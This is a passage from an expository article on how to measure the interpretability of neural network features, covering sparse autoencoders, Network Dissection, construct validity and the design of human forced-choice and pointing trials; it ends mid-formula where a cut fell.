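# How to Measure the Interpretability of Neural Network Features: What an Adequate Experimental Protocol Requires

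## Background: features, explanations and the measurement problem

A neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples. Engineers choose the training procedure, but training sets a very large number of internal weights, so even the people who built the network usually cannot say how it reaches its answers. Interpretability researchers try to find out how. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) splits this work into three steps: break the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test the hypothesis. When researchers call a part "interpretable", they loosely mean that a person can understand what makes it respond, but they have no agreed way to measure this.

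### Neurons, activations and features

A network passes its input through a series of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers from the layer before by learned weights, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple function, often one that turns negative totals into zero. The result is the neuron's activation, which measures how strongly it responds to that input. Language models compute activations separately for every token, which is a word or a piece of one. Convolutional networks, a common design for images, compute them separately for every location in the picture, so each neuron (researchers usually say "unit" here) produces a coarse map of where it responds.

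A layer's activations form a list of numbers, which is a point in a space with one axis per neuron. A direction in that space is a fixed mixture of neurons, such as three parts of one to four parts of another. A feature is any direction that researchers study as one thing. The simplest feature is a single neuron, whose direction is its own axis. Every feature also has an activation, which measures how strongly it responds to a given input.

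Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, define "feature" more strictly, as a structure whose activation predicts a human concept and also causally influences how the model expresses it. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a satisfying formal definition is still lacking. The looser definition is safer for measurement, because if a direction had to match a human concept to count as a feature, every feature would be interpretable by definition and there would be nothing left to measure.

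Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated kinds of input. This complicates using neurons as the unit of study, which would otherwise be convenient because the network's design already defines them. In the image network Inception v1, one neuron responds both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website) and Korean text. According to the essay *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, Geva and colleagues found in 2020 that the neurons they examined in a small language model fired on 3.6 identifiable patterns on average.

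### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. Overlapping features interfere with each other when they are active together, but this seldom happens because most features are rare. Korean text and HTTP requests, for example, seldom appear at the same token, so their features can share neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) is the best-known demonstration. It studied very small networks trained on artificial data, including one that had to fit five features into two dimensions. Superposition arose in ordinary training when the features were sparse, meaning active on few inputs.

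Barez and colleagues stress that superposition remains unproven for large language models. Neurons can also become mixed without it. Bricken and colleagues give a toy case with one on-off neuron and four equally common contexts, A to D, each followed by its own next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts perfectly after A but has to guess among three tokens after the other contexts. Its average loss, the penalty that training reduces, is then ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore ends with the mixed neuron, even though there is no superposition.

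Whatever the cause, researchers wanted better units than neurons, and since about 2023 they have mostly looked for them with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that researchers train on recorded activations of the first, which stays unchanged. Its task is to rewrite each list of activations **x** as a sum of a few feature directions **d**:

**x** ≈ **b** + f₁**d**₁ + f₂**d**₂ + f₃**d**₃ + …

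Here **b** is a constant offset and each f is the activation of one feature, which is zero or positive. Training reduces both the squared difference between **x** and its reconstruction and a penalty proportional to the sum of the f's. The penalty drives most of the f's to zero. The set of directions a sparse autoencoder learns is called its dictionary.

For example, suppose a layer has two neurons, three features and an offset of zero. The feature directions are (1, 0) for Korean text, (0, 1) for HTTP requests and (0.6, 0.8) for academic citations. A citation that activates only the citation feature, at 5, produces neuron activations of 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4).

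| Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | "Korean" feature | "HTTP" feature | "Citation" feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean text | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| HTTP request | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Academic citation | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Neuron 1 has an activation of 3 for both Korean text and a citation, so its activation alone cannot distinguish them. In the dictionary, each input has its own feature. The last row also shows why the penalty is needed. The point (3, 4) is exactly 5 times the citation direction, but it is also exactly 3 times the Korean direction plus 4 times the HTTP direction. The penalty is proportional to 5 for the single feature and to 7 for the pair, so it steers training toward the description with one active feature.

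Real dictionaries are much larger. Bricken and colleagues recorded 8 billion lists of activations from a layer of 512 neurons and trained dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 features. They studied one with 4,096 features in detail.

A sparse autoencoder yields candidate features rather than a definitive list of the network's components. Barez and colleagues report that when researchers train the same sparse autoencoder on the same data from different random starting points, often fewer than half of the features recur. The reconstructed activations also lose information. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* reports that when researchers inserted a dictionary of 16 million features into OpenAI's GPT-4, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. Neither of the two terms in the autoencoder's training objective measures human understanding,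 so whether a person can make sense of any given feature is as open a question as it was for neurons.

### Studying a feature through its strongest examples

To find out what a feature responds to, researchers usually run a large collection of texts or images through the network, rank them by the feature's activation, and look for what the top ten or twenty share. An explanation is whatever a judge receives to help them understand the feature. It can be the top examples, a sentence that summarizes them, or a heatmap that marks where in each image the feature responds.

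The top-ranked examples are a small sample that makes a feature's label look more accurate than it is. One of the features that Bricken and colleagues examined responds to Arabic script, which makes up only 0.13 per cent of the training tokens. Where the feature's activation was above 5, 98 per cent of the tokens were in Arabic script, compared with 25 per cent where it was barely active. Someone who had seen only the strongest examples would have confidently labelled the feature "Arabic script" without knowing about the weak responses. They would also have missed its failure to activate on several instances of the Arabic prefix for "the", where a different feature fired instead. The label is still good, since Arabic script accounts for 81 per cent of all the tokens on which the feature is active, but establishing this required a test over the whole range of activations.

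Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, treat a description of a feature as a hypothesis and rank the evidence for it. Support is weak if the description rests only on selected activating examples, and moderate if it predicts the feature's activation on unseen examples, both positive and negative. Strong support requires difficult negative examples and a description that distinguishes the feature from similar ones.

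The researchers chose Arabic script because a program can easily recognise it from its character codes. They had no such program for a feature that responds to text about fantasy games. For most features, a judge, either a person or a model, has to read the explanation and determine what it implies for a new input.

### An early score: Network Dissection

One way to avoid judges is to fix the possible answers in advance. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) used Broden, a collection of images from five existing data sets with labels for objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours, most of them marked pixel by pixel. It compared every unit in a layer of an image network with each of 1,197 labelled concepts.

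For each unit, the method sets a threshold that the unit's activation exceeds at 0.5 per cent of all image locations. It enlarges the unit's activation map to the size of the image and marks the area above the threshold. For each concept, it then divides the area that the marked region and the concept's label share by the area that at least one of them covers, with both areas summed over the images. This ratio, the intersection over union, is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. Bau and colleagues called a unit a detector for a concept when the ratio exceeded 0.04, and they scored a layer by the number of different concepts its units detect. This cutoff is low, since a unit and a concept that each cover 100 pixels and share 8 of them exceed it with a ratio of 8/192, or just under 0.042.

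The method produced at least one finding that would have been hard to get by eye. Bau and colleagues randomly rotated the axes of a layer, so that each new "unit" was a mixture of the old ones. The rotation preserved all the information in the layer, but the number of detected concepts fell by 80 per cent. By this measure, the original units are more interpretable than random mixtures of them, and a network's performance on its task does not determine how interpretable its units are.

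However, as Bau and colleagues acknowledge, a unit that matches an understandable concept scores badly if Broden has no label for it. To check the labels, they took units that people had already found interpretable, showed raters 15 images with the most activating regions highlighted, and asked whether a given phrase described most of them. In the last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71 per cent of the automatic labels and 91 per cent of the labels that people had written. In the first layer they accepted 37 and 82 per cent respectively, because Broden had too few colours and textures to name what those units respond to. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) go further and argue that Network Dissection conflates interpretability with alignment to a set of concepts.

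### From a working experiment to a standard

Reliability is how consistent a score is across repeated measurements. If someone steps on a bathroom scale three times in a minute, a reliable scale might read 70 kilograms each time, while an unreliable one might read 66, 74 and 70. Validity is how well a score reflects the property its users say it measures. A scale that always adds five kilograms is reliable but gives the wrong weight. Validity also depends on the claim, since even a perfect scale is a poor measure of fitness.

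By these standards, Network Dissection is fairly reliable, but its validity is uncertain. It gives the same count for the same network and images, and Bau and colleagues found similar counts when they retrained a network from different random starting points. The count measures agreement with a particular vocabulary, which may not reflect how well people understand the features.

A protocol is the full procedure for turning a feature into a score, from sampling the inputs to analysing the answers. Many protocols have worked once, with one network, one collection of inputs and one group of judges. For a protocol to serve as a standard, other teams must be able to apply it to other networks and get comparable numbers. The field does not yet have such a standard. Barez and colleagues complain of incompatible metrics, results on hand-picked examples and missing comparisons with simple baselines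 such as random activations. Lamsiyah and colleagues, who reviewed 138 studies of sparse autoencoders, found that differences in aims and experimental settings complicate any conclusion about how well the method works. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single metric of whether their sparse autoencoder was working, found nothing satisfactory, and relied in part on inspecting features by hand. Some features made no sense to them at first but did after a closer look, which suggests that a verdict of "uninterpretable" can depend on how closely the judge looks.

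A protocol suitable as a standard would have to be scalable, meaning that it can cover many features and many models with the resources researchers have. This is hard with human judges. Zimmermann and colleagues had judges pick which of two images activates a feature more (a forced-choice task) and covered 80 features in each of nine models, 720 in total. Colin and colleagues covered about 6,000 features across six models, with some 13,400 usable responses from 377 people, by asking only a few questions about each feature. Asking ten questions about each feature in the largest dictionary in *Towards Monosemanticity* would require 1.3 million answers. Language models now do much of the scoring mainly because human scoring would require so many answers.

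It would also have to be robust in two ways. First, its conclusion should survive choices that should make no difference, such as the random seed or the wording of an input. Network Dissection passes one test of this kind. Bau and colleagues report that moving the 0.04 threshold changes how many units count as detectors but leaves the order of the networks stable. Second, judges should get no credit for answers they can reach without understanding the feature. Colin and colleagues tested this on the forced-choice task by replacing the most activating images in the explanation with images from the middle of the ranking, which carry little or no information about the feature. For one of the two networks they tested, participants still got 60 per cent of answers right, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

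## Deciding what the score is supposed to measure

Researchers have to decide what the score should measure before they design any trials. People can beat chance on forced-choice questions without a useful explanation. This is a serious flaw if the score is meant to measure how well people understand a feature, but harmless if it is only meant to measure how often they pick the right image, by whatever means.

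### Five definitions of an interpretable feature

At least five definitions of interpretability are in use. Each is based on a different thing a judge can do, and each supports a different claim.

| Definition | What the judge does | Claim that a high score supports |
|---|---|---|
| Predict when | Decides which new inputs activate the feature, or how strongly | People can tell which inputs the feature responds to |
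| Point to where | Marks the place in a new input where the feature is active | People know which part of the input matters |
| Describe | Writes down what the feature represents | People can put the feature into words |
| Belong together | Looks for one theme in the strongest examples | The strongest responses have something in common |
| Predict the effect | Says how the output changes when researchers alter the activation | People know what the feature does in the network |

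The forced-choice task uses the first definition. Colin and colleagues use the second and third, which they call localizability and semanticity. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) measures the fourth without asking any questions, by averaging the similarity between a feature's five most activating images. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) splits this idea in two, measuring separately how clear the common theme is and whether the examples contain several distinct themes. The fifth definition concerns a feature's effects further on in the network. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* separates explanations of these effects from explanations of what makes a component activate, and only causal tests can check explanations of effects.

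The same feature can score well on some of these definitions and badly on others. Suppose that a feature in an image network responds to the spot where a bird's foot grips a branch. A judge sees its nine most activating photographs, all of perched birds, and concludes that it responds to birds. Asked whether a new photograph of a robin on a twig or one of a lorry activates the feature, the judge correctly picks the robin. Asked to click on the place where the feature is active, the judge wrongly clicks on the robin's head. The description "birds" is also wrong, since the feature doesn't respond to ducks on a pond. The feature does well on the fourth definition because the nine photographs look alike. On the fifth, a judge who expects the network to stop recognising birds when the feature is removed will be wrong if the network relies mainly on beaks and feathers.

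Conversely, if the feature responded to gripping in general, its top images might show a bird on a branch, a hand on a railing and a clamp on a pipe. A program that compares whole photographs would find little similarity among them, but a judge who worked out that they all show gripping could predict, locate and describe the feature's responses.

A third case comes from language models. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), automated scoring is meant to quantify whether a feature responds to a single coherent concept. The usual procedure has a language model write an explanation, tests the explanation on prediction tasks and combines the results. But if a polysemantic neuron responds to Korean text and to HTTP requests, a judge who reads the explanation "Korean text or HTTP requests" could predict its activation perfectly. A high score therefore shows that the explanation predicts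 well, but doesn't show that the feature has one meaning.

It is less clear how often real features behave like these examples. Colin and colleagues found that their two tasks mostly agreed. Across six models, the average score for pointing had a correlation of 0.84 with the average score for how well people's descriptions fitted the images. But six models are few, and averages can agree even when the scores for individual features do not. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) compared six standard metrics for sparse autoencoders on images, including reconstruction error and sparsity, with a score for how well a language model could predict activations from an explanation. The standard metrics correlated neither with that score nor with one another. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) likewise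 found no meaningful relation between how sparsely a unit is active and how well people did on its forced-choice questions, so sparsity is a poor substitute for a judge's score.

### A score belongs to a feature, an explanation and a judge

In the bird example, the judge failed at pointing because the photographs did not show where the feature was active. The same judge might have clicked in the right place if heatmaps had highlighted the feet. An ornithologist might have noticed that every bird in the set was perching and succeeded without heatmaps. The score changes across these cases even though the feature is the same.

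Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel acknowledge in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024) that their score for image models is "not a general property of a unit" because it depends on the explanation method. Scores for text also depend on the models used to produce them. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) reports from earlier work that larger models write better explanations and so produce higher scores, and that using a smaller model as the judge lowers scores on some simple tasks.

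Psychologists have found that a test score can reflect the judge's general tendencies instead of what the test is supposed to measure. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, describe tests that measured empathy by how well someone could predict the questionnaire answers of a person they had briefly observed. A mathematical analysis showed that the scores depended on how the judge tended to see people in general, so they were not evidence that the judge had noticed anything about the particular person.

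A low score thus has three possible causes. The feature may have no common theme, the explanation may leave out what matters, or the judge may lack the knowledge or attention to use it. Researchers can separate these only by changing one and keeping the other two fixed. If an explanation with heatmaps scores higher, the old explanation was at fault. If the score stays low with every explanation and judge they try, the feature is the most likely cause, though a better explanation might still exist. A high score is easier to interpret because it shows that at least one explanation conveyed the feature to at least one judge. This holds only if the judge needed the explanation, and *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) describes shortcuts in evaluation data that can inflate scores.

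Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that combining scores over several explanation methods would give a more general score. How to combine them depends on what the score is meant to show. Suppose 20 per cent of clicks land on the bird's foot when judges see only photographs, and 90 per cent when they also see heatmaps. The average, 55 per cent, measures how well people do with a typical explanation. The maximum, 90 per cent, measures how well they do with the best explanation tried so far, which is closer to what most people mean when they call a feature interpretable.

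### Human judgement, model judges and usefulness

The case for human judgement starts from the goal of the work, which Zimmermann and colleagues call "inherently human-centric" because people should end up understanding the network better, whatever tools researchers use. Klindt and colleagues add that it is impossible to state necessary and sufficient conditions for many everyday categories. They see little hope of defining "interpretable" formally and prefer to measure human judgement directly.

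The score should measure what people can do, not how sure they feel. In Colin and colleagues' experiment, people were most confident about the features of DINOv2, an image model from Meta, but it came last of the six models on the pointing task. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) gives the older example of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly mattered to a network's decision. The maps look convincing, but in one experiment they did not help people predict what the network would do, and in another they helped only a little.

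The main argument for using models as judges is that they cost less than people. The human experiments on nine image models cost at least 12,000 dollars, whereas Zimmermann and colleagues' automated score covers more than 70 million units in 835 models. For text, *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* reports that a system from the research group EleutherAI cut the cost of OpenAI's original method by a factor of about 150. Zimmermann and colleagues also point out that researchers can optimise whatever they can measure at scale, so a cheap score could help them train more interpretable networks. This argument treats the model as a substitute for human judges, so its score is useful only to the extent that it agrees with their judgments.

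A bolder argument is that the model's score could replace the human one. Cronbach and Meehl describe how the thermometer replaced the human sense of heat as the standard. People first trusted it because it roughly agreed with their sense of hot and cold. They then found that different observers got the same reading and that melting points barely varied on its scale. Finally, a theory of moving particles explained why it worked. Model judges roughly agree with human judges in some settings, but they have no obvious counterpart to the melting points or the theory.

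Others would judge an explanation by its usefulness. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* defines understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve other practical goals. Barez and colleagues turn this into a subtraction:

utility = P(correct prediction with the explanation) − P(correct prediction without it)

If people correctly predict 70 per cent of a model's answers with an explanation and 55 per cent without, the explanation's utility is 0.15. The subtraction removes credit for what people could have guessed anyway. A second version counts how many of the model's errors people can fix. Barez and colleagues worry that researchers who only ask whether explanations are understandable will reward persuasive ones over accurate ones. The weakness of measuring utility is that the score depends on the task. Lalor and Guo (2022),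 in *Measuring algorithmic interpretability*, object that such studies cannot show why one algorithm is more interpretable than another. An explanation of the bird-foot feature could also be perfectly accurate and have zero utility if the network hardly uses the feature.

Most papers claim that people can understand what a feature responds to, and human performance has to be the criterion for that claim. A model's score is evidence for it only where someone has checked that the score agrees with human performance. The exception is an explanation written for another model to read, for instance in automated monitoring, where the model judge is the intended user. A claim of usefulness needs a separate test.

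### Construct validity

Like anxiety and intelligence, understanding is not directly observable. Psychologists call a postulated attribute of this kind a construct, and a score has construct validity to the extent that it measures the intended construct. According to Cronbach and Meehl, construct validity becomes important whenever no single outside criterion is good enough to show what a score measures, and researchers validate an inference from a test, not the test itself. For example, a forced-choice score may be good evidence that people can predict when a feature is active but poor evidence that they know what the feature does.

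Evidence for what a test measures comes from several related predictions. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, a test correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. The test could equally measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. The case for anxiety is stronger if scores also correlate with how tense other students think the person is, and stronger still if they do not correlate with social class or career aims, as a measure of ambition probably would.

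*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applies the idea to computer systems and warns against confusing a construct with the procedure used to measure it. One of its cases is a model that American hospitals used to find the patients who most needed extra care. The model predicted the cost of care as a substitute for need. Black patients had less access to care, so their costs were much lower than those of white patients with comparable needs, and they made up only 18 per cent of the patients the model selected.

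Three of the tests that Jacobs and Wallach describe carry over directly to interpretability scores:

- Convergent validity: the score should correlate with other measures of the same construct. A feature that people can locate should usually be one whose activation they can predict.
- Discriminant validity: the score should not follow something unrelated, such as how fluently the explanation is written.
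- Predictive validity: the score should predict related facts that played no part in calculating it, such as how quickly people spot a deliberately wrong explanation.

None of these gives a simple yes-or-no answer, and convergent validity can mislead. Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement with a measure that nobody has properly validated creates a false sense of security. Two automated scores may agree only because they use the same language model and the same questions.

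Disagreement between metrics is also hard to interpret. Cronbach and Meehl point out that when two tests of one construct fail to correlate, either test may be flawed, or the construct may be badly conceived. The metrics that Chiaburu and colleagues compared may be bad measures of interpretability, or "interpretability" may be several constructs under one name. They lean towards the second reading, and the bird example supports them. Jacobs and Wallach advise stating which understanding of a contested construct is meant, because otherwise nobody can meaningfully compare measures of it. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) notes that construct validity has received limited attention in AI evaluation.

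### Falsifiable claims

A claim is falsifiable if some possible result would show that it is wrong. Leavitt and Morcos argue that interpretability research has relied too much on intuition and too little on such claims. They show how to improve one in steps, using neurons that respond selectively to particular features:

1. Very weak: selective neurons are the "foundation" of how networks function. No result could contradict this.
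2. Weak: if selectivity is important, selective neurons should exist. This is testable, but finding some proves little without knowing how many would arise by chance.
3. Average: if selectivity is necessary for the highest accuracy, removing selective neurons should lower accuracy.
4. Strong: removing neurons selective for curves, say, should lower accuracy on images of round objects, in proportion to how selective the neurons are. If the network relies more on directions spread over many neurons, removing those directions should do more damage.

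The last version is strong because it specifies the size and place of the effect and tests the claim against a rival. The same steps work for interpretability scores. "The features in this dictionary are interpretable" is too vague to test. "Judges will do better than chance" is testable, but Colin and colleagues' participants met that standard even with nearly uninformative images. "Judges will score at least five percentage points higher on these features than on single neurons" is better. A strong version adds that the advantage will vanish when researchers swap the explanations for those of other features. If it remains, the judges were relying on something other than the correct explanations.

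*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) requires still more of claims about what causes a network's faults. Such claims need a stable unit, predictable effects when researchers intervene on it, and clear criteria for success. Stability is a problem for sparse autoencoders, whose features often change from one training run to the next. Clear criteria are easier to supply, but meeting them is much weaker evidence if researchers chose them after seeing the results. Leavitt and Morcos warn that decisions made during a study, such as which answers to exclude or when to stop collecting data, can produce misleading conclusions.

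### What to write down before collecting data

Researchers need to write down four choices first. The claim should name one of the five definitions and the kind of explanation, such as "People who see a feature's nine top-activating images with heatmaps can tell which of two new images activates the feature more."

The population is the set of features that the claim covers. "All features in the dictionary" and "the features that most affect the network's answers" are different populations, and a result for one may not hold for the other. To draw conclusions about the whole network, researchers need a sample that represents it.

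The protocol needs to describe the judge in enough detail for someone else to use a comparable one. For people, this includes what they know and how they were trained for the task, and for a language model, which model it is and what instructions it receives. Barez and colleagues note that explanations that make sense to interpretability researchers may be opaque to experts in the feature's subject, and vice versa.

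The last choice is the smallest difference in scores that would matter. With enough answers, almost any difference becomes statistically detectable. If two dictionaries score 80 and 81 per cent on 100,000 independent answers each, the gap is more than five times its standard error, yet few people would choose a dictionary because of it. No theory fixes the threshold, and Barez and colleagues say such cutoffs need calibrating against data. A team could start from a practical decision, such as how much better a new dictionary would have to score to justify the cost of training it.

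## Designing the trial for human judges

After writing down the claim, researchers have to turn it into a question that a person can answer in a few seconds. Studies of image models have mostly used the forced-choice task, and researchers have designed newer tasks to address its weaknesses.

### One forced-choice trial

The judge sees two panels of nine photographs each. The photographs on the right activate the feature strongly, and those on the left activate it weakly or push its activation below zero. Two new photographs, the query images, appear between the panels, one from each end of the feature's range. The judge picks the one that belongs with the right-hand panel by clicking a number beside it, from 1 ("not confident") to 3 ("very confident"). A green frame then marks the correct answer, and the next trial shows a different feature.

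Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, devised this trial to study Inception v1. They averaged each feature's activation map into one number per photograph and ranked 50,000 photographs by that number. Because of the averaging, a photograph with one intense response to a small eye can rank as a weaker example than a photograph with a faint response everywhere.

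Judges don't need to know anything about neural networks. Borowski and colleagues told lay participants that the panels showed a computer program's favourite and non-favourite images, and asked which query image would also be a favourite. These participants did about as well as people familiar with image networks. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, participants learned the task from practice trials, and the instructions did not mention colours or shapes. Mentioning these could have steered participants towards particular strategies. Feedback can steer them too. Several of Borowski's lay participants said it helped them learn new strategies, and it reinforces any strategy that works, including shortcuts.

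Forcing judges to choose an answer keeps their reluctance to guess from affecting the score. Biessmann and Refiano (2019), in *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models*, asked people whether a partly hidden face looked angry or happy, and let them answer "I don't know". With 6 per cent of the pixels visible, 1,197 of 1,860 answers were "I don't know". With the fewest pixels, accuracy was as low as 20 per cent, well below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, presumably because "I don't know" earned no credit. A low score under those rules may mean that people couldn't recognise the expression, or only that they didn't want to guess.

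The price of forcing a choice is that judges get many answers right by luck. Suppose a judge knows the answer to a share k of the items and guesses on the rest:

accuracy = k + (1 − k)/2, so k = 2 × accuracy − 1

An accuracy of 75 per cent then means the judge knew only half the answers. Real judges also have hunches, so the formula is only approximate, but it shows why 60 per cent is a poor result.

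### Choosing the reference images

Natural photographs can be ambiguous explanations because they show many things at once. As *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* points out, the photographs that most strongly activate a feature that responds to feathers would mostly show birds, so a judge could not tell whether feathers, beaks or blue sky mattered. Synthetic images are meant to avoid this problem. A program starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the feature's activation, so in principle the image contains only what the feature responds to.

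Borowski and colleagues expected synthetic images to beat natural photographs, which they included as a simple baseline. In their first experiment, 10 people answered questions about 45 features with natural references, synthetic references or none at all. They were right 92 per cent of the time with natural photographs and 82 per cent with synthetic images. By the formula above, they knew 84 and 64 per cent of the answers. Without references they were close to chance, which confirms that the query images alone revealed little about the answers. Compared with synthetic images, natural photographs also made people more confident and their correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster.

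Natural references may have an unfair advantage because the query images are also natural photographs. As with the perched birds, a judge can pick the right query without working out what the feature responds to. Borowski and colleagues argue that natural queries are the right test because researchers mainly want to explain how networks behave on natural inputs. That justifies the queries, but it doesn't show that judges isolated the feature. The synthetic references also produced activations about ten times as large as the photographs did. When the researchers stopped the program early to match the photographs' activations, the images hardly resembled anything meaningful.

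The second experiment, with 23 people and 80 features, varied the number of images in the explanation. With natural photographs, accuracy rose from 73 per cent for a single strongly activating image to 91 per cent for nine strongly and nine weakly activating images. With synthetic images, it rose from 64 to 72 per cent. Adding strong images and adding weak ones both tended to help, especially with natural photographs. A judge who sees a single photograph of a red bus can't tell whether the feature responds to red, to buses or to wheels, but nine photographs rule out most of these possibilities.

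The weakly activating images are harder to justify. A judge can learn from them that, for example, blue buses do not activate the feature. But some participants in the first experiment reported using them for elimination. If one query image clearly belonged with the weak panel, they chose the other. Borowski and colleagues therefore varied the panels in the second experiment. Accuracy improved when they included the weak panel, but the improvement could come from a better understanding of the feature or from easier elimination.

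Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, tried to keep the weak panel while removing the shortcut of sorting images by subject. If a feature responds to fish scales, its strongest images show fish and its weakest may show dogs, so a judge can separate them without noticing the scales. The researchers looked up the category labels of the strong images and searched the 400 weakest images for nine with the same labels. Where they found too few, they used broader categories. This worked for all but one of their features.

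They ran the task with and without this matching, once with single neurons and once with directions that an algorithm had found:

| Weak panel | Accuracy, single neurons | Accuracy, directions found by the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Unmatched | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| Matched by category | 76.2% | 85.1% |

If judges had relied heavily on sorting by subject and the matching had stopped them, accuracy should have fallen clearly in both columns. It fell by 2.6 percentage points on neurons and rose by 1.6 on the other directions. Both changes are small, given margins of about 1.5 points on each figure and different participants in each experiment. After looking through the trials, the researchers called the fix only partly successful. Matching the nine references also cannot help much if the weakly activating query image still shows a different subject. A team that wants to keep the weak panel should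 match the query images as well.

### Setting the difficulty

The difficulty of a trial depends largely on the query images. Borowski and colleagues chose theirs from the extremes of activation to find the best performance the explanations could support. Their 92 per cent accuracy is therefore close to an upper limit, and they warn that the result may not hold for less extreme queries.

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* started with a similar method. To prepare 20 trials for a feature, it took the feature's 180 most activating images as references and the next 20 as queries. It split the references into nine groups by rank and gave each trial one image from each group, so that every trial's references covered the same range of activations. Using several trials also kept a feature's score from depending on one lucky pair of images.

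The researchers then made the task harder for two networks, ResNet-50 and a version of it trained on many more images with captions. They left the references alone and took the queries from less extreme parts of the range. The percentiles make the first step look small, but the feature's ranking of the 1.28 million images in the collection gives a different impression:

| Difficulty | Source of the strongly activating query | Approximate rank |
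|---|---|---|
| Easy | Just below the references | 181 to 200 |
| Medium | 99th percentile | 12,800 |
| Hard | 95th percentile | 64,000 |
| Very hard | 85th percentile | 192,000 |

The researchers also replaced the weakly activating queries with less extreme ones. With natural references, accuracy fell sharply at the 99th percentile and kept falling as the task got harder, while with synthetic references it was already close to chance at the 99th percentile. Accuracy fell for almost every feature, but a high score on the easy task did not reliably predict a small drop. Scores on the easy task are therefore a poor substitute for scores on a harder one, even for ranking features within a single network.

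The harder task is fair only if the feature responds to the same thing at both activation levels. The researchers considered that a feature's activations might have two peaks, a large one for most images and a small one at the very top for images of one particular kind. The references would then come from the small peak and the harder queries from the large one, so judges would be asked about a response they had never been shown. The researchers plotted the activations of 15 randomly chosen features and found a single peak that tapered off smoothly, so they expected the queries and references to reflect similar behaviour.

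This evidence is weaker than it looks because the 15 features came from GoogLeNet (Inception v1), not from either of the networks in the difficulty experiment. A single peak also doesn't guarantee that a feature responds to only one thing. If a neuron responds strongly to cat faces and a little less strongly to the fronts of cars, its activations can taper off smoothly while the images change from cats to cars. Similarly, the weakest responses of the Arabic-script feature that Bricken and colleagues studied were mostly to other text.

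The harder task is a fair test of the claim that people know what the feature responds to across its range. Low scores count against that claim, but they do not show whether the problem is the feature or the explanation, because the references still come only from the top of the range. A team could separate the two by adding references from the middle of the range and checking whether accuracy recovers. The easy task is appropriate if the claim is only that people can recognise what the strongest examples share.

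Difficulty also affects how well a test distinguishes between explanations. Biessmann and Refiano compared three methods for deciding which pixels of a face mattered most to a network. They showed 62 people between 5 and 60 per cent of each image, starting with the pixels the method ranked highest. The methods differed most when about 15 per cent of the pixels were visible. Above 45 per cent, people reliably recognised the face's emotion with all three. If the researchers had tested only the easiest level, they would have concluded that the methods were equally good. A forced-choice study should therefore include at least one difficulty level at which judges do well above chance but still make plenty of mistakes.

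### Localizability: pointing to the feature

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin and colleagues dropped the task of choosing between two images, partly because judges can choose by elimination. Their judges see a synthetic image and nine photographs that strongly activate the feature, each with a heatmap. In the localizability task, they then see one new photograph and click where they think the feature is active. The task assumes that the feature is active somewhere in the photograph, so it cannot test whether judges would notice if the feature were absent.

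The answer key is a heatmap of the new photograph, made with a method called RISE. RISE hides random parts of an image many times and records how the activation changes, which gives every pixel a value for how much it matters. To score a click, Colin and colleagues first find its percentile p, the share of pixels in the heatmap whose value is no higher than the one at the clicked spot. They also find the percentile m of the heatmap's mean value. In a heatmap with one small hot area, most pixels are below the mean, so m is well above 0.5. The score s is then:

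- s = 0.5 × p/m, if p is below m
- s = 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − m)/(1 − m), otherwise

Suppose the mean heat is at percentile 0.70. A judge who clicks on the bird's foot, at percentile 0.91, scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.21/0.30 = 0.85. A judge who clicks on its head, at percentile 0.35, scores 0.5 × 0.35/0.70 = 0.25. A click on a spot with the mean heat scores 0.5.

Colin and colleagues call 0.5 the chance level and present the score as comparable across features for that reason. But a judge who clicks at random does not average 0.5 unless the mean happens to coincide with the median. A share m of random clicks falls below the mean, where scores average 0.25, and the rest average 0.75:

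average score for random clicks = 0.25m + 0.75(1 − m) = 0.75 − 0.5m

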